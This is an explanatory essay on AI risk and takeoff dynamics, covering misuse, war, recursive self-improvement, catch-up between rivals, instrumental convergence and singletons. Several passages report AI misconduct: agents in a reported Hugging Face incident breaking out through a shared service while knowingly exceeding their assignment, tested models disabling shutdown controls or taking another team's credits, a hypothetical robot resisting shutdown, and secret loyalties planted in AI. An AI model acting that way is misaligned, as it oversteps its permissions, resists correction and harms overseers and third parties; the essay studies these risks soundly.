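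Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in a newsletter a prototype computer worm that academics in Toronto and Cambridge built with the software company ServiceNow. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another. This one uses an AI model to devise a separate strategy for each target, and runs the model on the machines it has already infected. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so no company could stop the worm by closing an account. The prototype shows that such a worm can be built, but not how much damage one would do against well-defended networks.

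The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree that misuse is a real danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new AI ability. In biology, they expect AI to lower some information barriers, but an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can already act on those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not AI is involved.

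Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on cyber attacks is historical. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Defenders used them too, often with deeper access than attackers had to the systems being tested. But such a change can be rough. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major e-commerce sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

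Misuse is mainly a state risk, because each month that people can launch an attack others cannot stop is another chance that someone will. Speed adds to this risk when attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. For example, suppose hospitals need until 2030 to secure their systems. They are exposed for one year if AI that can break into those systems becomes widely available in 2029, and for three years if it arrives in 2027. Faster AI would not lengthen the exposure if it brought the repairs forward by the same amount, but finding a flaw is often quicker than getting thousands of hospitals to install the fix.

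Restricting the most capable models can give defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan think that it will be short, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that a cheaper way to train models could end it suddenly. Delay therefore mainly helps defenders who are ready to use it.

### War over a shift in power

A race to build advanced AI could start a war before anyone builds superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this might happen. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Weaker nuclear states might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. A country's AI strength is also harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so two governments could disagree about which is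 stronger and both expect to win.

Speed most directly affects how much states fear their rivals' future power. A state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful next year may prefer to fight now, because it cannot rely on the rival to keep its promises once it is that strong. If the same shift takes ten years, the change in any one year is smaller and diplomats have time to bargain. Speed itself adds to this transition risk, but the danger depends on how unevenly the two sides advance. If both improved equally fast, neither would have this reason to attack. Shorter decision times would still be a state risk, present in every crisis until governments changed the systems.

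Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks on a rival's AI programme might not work. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so attacking each other's data centres would be extremely dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. AI might also reduce the risk of war by helping states monitor arms agreements or make commitments they cannot easily break. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

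### A century of change in a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that institutions would struggle to keep up even if developers solved misalignment. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it supports ten times as much AI work as the year before.

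Fast growth in AI's research effort makes hardly any difference while AI contributes little of the total. But suppose AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of effort, and a year later humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25. Total effort has then grown thirteenfold. Progress would grow by less, because some research depends on slow or expensive experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect smaller gains in drug development than in mathematics.

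They illustrate the danger by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the real crisis, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

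The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. If everything sped up equally, history would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Aligned AI could give governments advice, but governments would face some decisions before such advisers existed, and agreements to share power may be possible only before one side has most of it.

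This argument applies to all four routes because each is more dangerous if people respond too slowly. It does not establish that fast progress is worse overall, since faster progress would also bring medical advances and better tools for making decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse explicitly do not claim that it is worse overall. They conclude that governments should prepare, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no small group can seize control.

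### Losing influence gradually

Humanity could also lose control without a crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI takes over these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to respond to what citizens and workers want. People might still vote and own property but have little influence over what happens. If they could never regain that influence, this would be an existential catastrophe.

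This is mainly a state risk, because dependence on AI deepens with every year of use. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen without any single dramatic advance, so slowing the most capable AI would not prevent it if businesses and governments kept handing more work to existing systems. Faster AI might only make the loss happen sooner. It would add danger if institutions came to depend on AI before legislators had settled which decisions must stay with people, because those decisions would then be harder to take back.

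The argument is weakest in claiming that people would lose influence permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how influence could fade but has to assume that nothing reverses the process. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions is not the same as permanently losing control, as long as people can still overrule or replace the systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A financial crash or a public backlash could give people a chance to reclaim some of the influence they had given up.

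### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that AI is about to escape human control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. They expect profound changes and don't claim that AI will stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which restates the essay, argues that AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, not when developers create a new capability. On this view, people have many opportunities to intervene, and how fast capabilities improve matters less than it seems to.

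Deployment involves four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses how large the gap between a capable model and a useful product can be. Even simple changes in habit take time. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models until OpenAI made the switch automatic, nearly a year after their release. Organisations can be much slower. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious.

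For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence. An AI can improve its own design, but not the external conditions it depends on, such as real-world testing, access to data and permission to act. An August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance* reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI by limiting what it can reach and do, without first giving it the right goals or making a scientific breakthrough.

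Their defence against misuse is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They don't rely on slow adoption to prevent misuse, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. They prefer resilience to restricting AI because a restriction protects people only while it holds, whereas a better-defended hospital is safer whatever the source of the attack. They acknowledge that governments have done little of this work so far.

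This is the strongest case against slowing AI for safety, and much of it has held up. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, so new benchmark results do not refute it. It also fits gradual disempowerment better than the pessimism of the researchers who proposed that scenario does, since slow adoption gives voters and courts time to object. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which is now more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues whose title includes the claim that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans", though that does not necessarily mean they are better at persuading people to harm themselves.

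The Hugging Face incident is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It happened during testing inside OpenAI, some of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the victim was another company. The harm therefore came before deployment or adoption. However, the agents got out through a shared software service that did not keep its users apart, and better isolation could have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can fix ordinary security failures like this without completely solving misalignment. OpenAI did learn from the attack, but the safeguards came afterward. Learning this way is reasonable while failures are small enough to survive, and it works better when developers can fix the problems of one generation of AI before the next arrives.

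## Could AI that improves AI turn a small lead into an overwhelming one?

Recursive self-improvement could leave developers little time between one generation of AI and the next. It could also give one company a lead that nobody else could close, because each better AI gets more research done on the same chips. Whether the company becomes dominant depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how quickly rivals catch up.

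*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea of self-improving AI to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. His argument doesn't settle whether one machine would pull ahead or many would advance together, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find a few deep insights and quickly go from unremarkable to unstoppable, perhaps within weeks. Hanson answered that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which organisations buy and copy from one another, so a lone project would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world combined.

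Events since then partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Modern AI grew out of many small improvements and heavy spending on chips, and several companies have stayed close together, much as Hanson expected. But one general method works for a wide range of mental tasks, and AI has begun to speed up its own development, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

### Returns to research

The modern version of the argument concerns software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because doubling the effort then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if r is below 1.

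Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes more work because the easier ideas have already been used. Together, these effects make each doubling take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.71 times as long if r = 2 and twice as long if r = 0.5.

Modest differences in r greatly change the pace of improvement. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) take about 17 months when r is 2, 30 months when r is 1, and more than 15 years when r is 0.5.

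Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that r could well be high enough for a software intelligence explosion, a runaway version of this loop that needs no additional chips. They base their view on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates a chance of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. These are the researchers' guesses, but they are more moderate than the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008.

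We cannot determine the value of r from past data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two errors in earlier analyses, with opposite implications. Some underestimated how fast software had been improving, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored innovations that help only at large scale. If many of the best ideas are of that kind, software cannot keep improving rapidly while the supply of chips stays the same.

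### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require chips. If progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, growing with the square root of each, then a hundredfold increase in labour alone makes progress ten times as fast. But if every new idea needs a fixed amount of experimenting, the extra researchers have to wait for chips, and progress hardly speeds up.

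Time is another constraint, because training a new AI from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson accept both constraints but think researchers could work around them, for example by testing more ideas on small models or by updating an existing model instead of starting again. Small models are a poor test of ideas that help only at large scale, which is why Epoch AI's point matters so much.

Forecasters have begun to build such delays into their models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its simulations to include the time it takes to train each new model. This somewhat slowed the simulated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing people. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed a 25 percent chance that unforeseen delays would put at least six months between fully automated coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually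 everything. By November, the group was citing a simple model by Davidson that, according to Lifland and colleagues' summary, predicts superintelligence in around a year if a software-only explosion happens.

Full automation might also only keep progress at its present rate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, raises this possibility in a 2026 report on automated AI research. If ideas keep getting harder to find, companies may need ever more automated researchers just to maintain that rate.

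### What AI already does for AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, but Anthropic suspects the true figure was lower.

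One reason to doubt the eightfold figure is that work other than coding can limit the benefit of faster coding, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa notes. If a researcher spends half the day writing code, and each project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant code can only double the number of projects. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's modelling, and the limit disappears if AI takes over the other work too.

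Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is moving into the work of improving AI. The company tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small model. The best Claude model made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and a newer one made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude agents have also run a research project on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. But people chose the question and how to score the results, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

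Choosing what to investigate seems to be the main job left to people, and the evidence about it is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent five months earlier. Using only moments when the human had made a mistake favors the AI, so the increase is more informative than the 64 percent figure itself.

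METR, an outside organization, measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measurement used an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

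Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, though, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI did not accelerate, so faster software improvement has to make up the difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and 9-fold for software. At those rates, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Better software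 depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two count equally, labour has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold.

Cotra estimates that the speed-up would need a boost of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten after several months because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. The agreement is striking, but Cotra neither worked on METR's assessment nor saw the redacted evidence, and the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for only a third, the same speed-up would need a twentyfold boost. A severe shortage of computing power would therefore make it harder to believe that AI caused the acceleration.

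Public data give weaker evidence of a speed-up. IFP points out that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it. A speed-up also does not prove that there is a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that an earlier speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and people developed that method. On a fourth index, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration.

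The evidence makes it likely that AI now speeds up research substantially in at least one company, but it does not show that r is above 1. A single large increase in research labour would also raise the pace for a while. To tell whether r is above 1, we would need to see whether the acceleration continues.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader six months behind, and some measure of AI doubles every D months, the leader's score is 2^(6/D) times the rival's. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months on its older trend, which gives a 1.8-fold gap. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026, which gives a 3.2-fold gap. The gap is larger because AI progresses more in six months, even though the rival is still only six months behind.

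| Doubling time | Gap if the rival is six months behind | Gap if the rival is one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1.8 months | 10-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.9 months | 100-fold | 2.2-fold |

If doubling times keep shrinking, the gap between the leader and a rival widens mostly late, so a race can look close until shortly before the gap becomes very large. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, as happens with software efficiency when r is about 1.2. A rival six months behind faces a 3.3-fold gap after six months, a 4.3-fold gap after a year, a 14-fold gap after two years, and a 96-fold gap after two and a half years.

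Mathematically, this curve goes to infinity after three years. A real technology would reach some limit first, and the rival would reach the same limit six months after the leader. The huge gap would be temporary unless the leader used it to stop the rival from catching up.

The leader could also progress faster than its rivals. If its AI doubles its pace of research while everyone else continues at the old speed, a six-month lead grows within a year to 18 months of ordinary progress. With the older seven-month doubling time, an 18-month lead is nearly a sixfold gap.

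None of these figures measures power. A 3.2-fold gap in time horizon means, for example, that the leader's AI has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 32 hours, while the rival's has an even chance of completing 10-hour tasks. The rival may still have more chips, money, factories or soldiers. But a small gap can decide a direct contest. An AI that finds a flaw in a rival's network one day before the defenders do may get in, even if the two sides' scores are almost the same.

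A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. To gain one through faster research, a company would have to turn its better AI into power outside the laboratory, such as control of other people's computers, superior weapons or overwhelming wealth, before rivals caught up or a government stepped in. Cyber attacks could come quickly because they need little new hardware, but weapons and factories take time to build even with perfect designs.

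A lead in AI can also pay for a lead in chips. Todd (2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) describes how revenue buys computing power, which keeps the cycle going. Todd's figures show that the first company does not always stay ahead. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year, while revenue at Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI employees, has been growing tenfold.

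### How rivals catch up

A rival does not have to repeat the leader's research. It can train its own AI on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. It can also hire the leader's staff, study open-weight models, or steal the leader's training methods or the model itself. A rival that stole the model could use it to do AI research, starting the same loop of AI improving AI.

These routes have kept some gaps short. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet protect themselves even against current AI agents. Lifland and colleagues now think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

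Rival companies are automating their research too. OpenAI has described how its research team uses coding agents, which took off there during 2026 (linked in Willison, 2026). Amodei says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. If several companies start using AI to improve AI within weeks of one another, each gets the same boost at nearly the same time.

But copying alone cannot put a developer ahead, and a stolen model still needs chips to run on. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that China has 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, so it could run far fewer copies of a stolen AI researcher than the United States could. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that a company keeps to itself. IFP warns that faster research could widen the gap between what companies use internally and what everyone else can buy. Companies already keep some information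 from competitors. For example, Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that could speed up other developers.

Copying also takes time, and the same delay leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. Suppose a rival needs three months to copy the leader's latest model. By the time the copy is ready, the leader's AI will be 1.3 times as capable as the copy if AI capability doubles every seven months, and ten times as capable if it doubles every 0.9 months.

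### When speed favours one winner

The size of the gap depends on the rival's delay divided by the doubling time. If AI progresses twice as fast and rivals also catch up twice as fast, the gap stays the same. For example, if the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, a rival six months behind must cut its delay to about three months to keep the gap at 1.8-fold. Faster progress favours a single winner only if catching up speeds up by less.

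A small lead is most likely to become overwhelming through a software-only explosion, in which AI improves only AI software, because one company could run it in secret on chips it already owns. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare this with two kinds that would start more slowly, one in which AI also improves chip technology and a "full-stack" one in which it also expands chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread power more widely because it would depend on many industries and countries. If they are right, a shortage of chips helps protect against a single winner by slowing AI's self-improvement and by giving everyone in the supply chain some influence over the leader. That protection is weaker if one company or country already owns most of the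 chips.

Faster AI therefore does not by itself make a single dominant AGI likely. That outcome becomes much more likely if r stays above 1 without extra chips, the leader keeps its best models secret, and the leader can use its advantage within a few months. Nobody has shown that the first condition holds, but companies already partly meet the second. If any of the three fails, fast progress is more likely to produce several very powerful AI systems at about the same time, and the dangers of rivalry would remain.

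## Could one AGI absorb most of the world's resources, and would that be a disaster or a protection?

People who fear a single dominant AGI often expect the AGI itself to turn a lead in research into wealth and power, whatever purpose its developers gave it.

### Why many goals lead to gathering resources

The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who warned in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. Extra computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to take some, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing. A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that an AI has a reason to get resources early, because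 it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest final goal might not limit an AI's use of resources. An AI whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there were 32, if it had no better use for them.

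In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents do not pursue everything useful to them. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI threatens humanity only if it values power so much, and people so little, that it would permanently disempower them to get it. The known failures of training are much milder, such as an AI that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

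Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to make the crude mistakes in the classic examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a chat is weak evidence about what an AI agent will do. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so knowing that they were exceeding their assignment.

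Direct tests find a little of this behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by nearly 16 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. These models sometimes broke rules to finish a task, which is very different from pursuing power in general.

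In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the argument. The paper treats an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random, and measures its power by the range of outcomes it can bring about. When one option clearly offers more power in this sense, such an AI is usually more likely to choose it.

Often, though, neither option clearly offers more power. Suppose four outcomes are possible. One option lets the AI rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others a one-in-six chance. An AI that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, and an AI that likes only one does better with the second. Nobody can predict which option the AI will choose without knowing its goals.

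Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything, is an exception because it serves nearly every goal. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for AIs with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less so for AIs that exist alongside others of similar strength. So the case for expecting an AGI to gather resources without limit is strongest if it is already far more powerful than its rivals.

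### Seizing, buying or outgrowing

An AGI, or the people who control it, could gain most of the world's resources by seizing them, buying them or outgrowing everyone else. Seizing them could be fastest, because the factories and power stations already exist. But it requires weapons, hacking or control of a government, and it gives the victims a strong reason to fight back.

Buying most of the world's resources would be very hard. Tom Davidson estimates in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on it, which is more than the United States government spends on physical capital, would own 2.5 percent after ten years. Owners can also refuse to sell, and governments can block the sale.

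Davidson focuses mainly on outgrowing, which requires no attack and breaks no international norm. Suppose an actor produces 2 percent of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent a year. The others start with 49 times as much, but the ratio of the actor's output to theirs grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.94, each year. The actor catches up with all of them combined in just under six years.

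| The actor's output | Everyone else's output | Time to reach half of world output | Time to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Grows 3 percent a year | 5.9 years | 9.2 years |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | 11.2 years | 17.6 years |
| Doubles every six months | Doubles every year | 5.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Doubles every year | Grows 3 percent a year for three years, then doubles every year | Never (stays at 13 percent) | Never |

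The result depends on how long the actor grows faster than everyone else. If the others match its growth after three years, its share stops rising at 13 percent. If both sides grow twice as fast (compare the second and third rows), the actor still reaches half of world output, but the others have half as long to respond.

### Limits on outgrowing the world

The calculation assumes that the actor can find enough energy, materials and factories. In the first row, it has to expand its output 58-fold to reach half, and by then it produces more than the whole world does today. Unless it became far more efficient, it would need a similar increase in electricity and metals. Building the power stations and mines to supply them would take much longer than copying software, which a company can do in minutes.

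Davidson applies this test to a single AI company. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To own more than the rest of the world by then, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years. In a later note, he wrote that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly. He still thinks one company is unlikely to succeed, though he calls it "surprisingly plausible".

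A country has a better chance. Davidson argues that once AGI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and at first grows by 4 percent a year, while the smaller grows by 2 percent. If each growth rate keeps rising in proportion to output, the larger economy will be six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

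Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those countries could still trade with one another and outgrow it, so a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to get ahead on its own. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

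No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised firms in several countries, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if output doubles every year, a country would recover in less than two years, and its leaders might accept that temporary loss to gain dominance.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the leader's answers. Much of the new industry might also be outside the leading country. American AI companies would make money by advising German workers in German factories, and the robots those factories built would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks the most likely attempt would come from the United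 States and its allies, by extending their export controls on chips, or from a small group that had seized power.

Copying could become harder once AI does the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong points out that a company whose researchers are all AIs has few people who could leak its secrets or work as spies. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

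That condition is hard to meet. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of the analysis, but outgrowing the world is the kind of power shift that could provoke a preventive war. The actor in the first row would still have only 13 percent of world output after three years, and its rivals could see that it was on course to outgrow them.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Other countries would eventually catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless it had already claimed the solar system's energy and materials. Partly for this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends working out the law on such claims before anyone can enforce one.

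### A single decision-maker at the top

One actor could have 90 percent of world output without controlling everyone else. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A state with 90 percent of world output would not be a singleton if a poorer state could still destroy its cities.

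The definition doesn't specify who decides or how well they rule. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence that stayed in the background and prevented only wars. Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and thinks one will probably form eventually because people have formed ever larger groups, from bands to states to international bodies.

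The strongest argument for a good singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers cannot. It could end arms races, stop a wasteful scramble for space, and prevent one group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops the argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

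Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Keeping the method secret would fail, because students would rediscover it. He argues that the world could survive such a discovery only by leaving what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, states have no reliable way to settle their highest-stakes disputes with each other, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Leaving that condition could require constant surveillance of everyone and a world authority able to overrule any state.

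Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim that it contains one. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Bostrom also sets his threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

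How fast technology advances matters because institutions take a long time to build. The superpowers lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom warns that the time between seeing a new danger and needing protection from it could be days.

The case against a singleton is that nothing outside it could correct its mistakes. When a country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. These protections would disappear under a single authority. Surveillance and other security technologies might also let it prevent every challenge from within. Bad rule could then last forever, which would be an existential catastrophe.

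A rough calculation shows when the trade might be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten independent powers each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing an existential catastrophe, for a combined state risk of about 1 percent a year. A single authority would remove this danger, but setting it up carries a 10 percent transition risk of permanent tyranny. Without the authority, the cumulative risk of catastrophe would reach 10 percent in about ten and a half years. If the chance of tyranny were 50 percent, matching it would take nearly 70 years. A singleton therefore looks better the longer people expect the dangerous period to last.

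### Rule by an AI, by people or by an institution

The chance of tyranny depends heavily on who would hold the power. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the rivalry between independent states with a hierarchy, but if its superintelligence escaped control, the AI could end up at the top. A misaligned AI ruler is probably the worst case, because it might have no use for people, it would not grow old, and nobody could count on a more humane successor.

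People could also rule through AI, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as a separate danger from an AI takeover. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with Davidson, discusses three ways it might happen. Leaders could make the AI systems in the army and civil service loyal to them personally. Developers could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later use. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup. Davidson judges the chance to be about 10 percent over the next 30 years.

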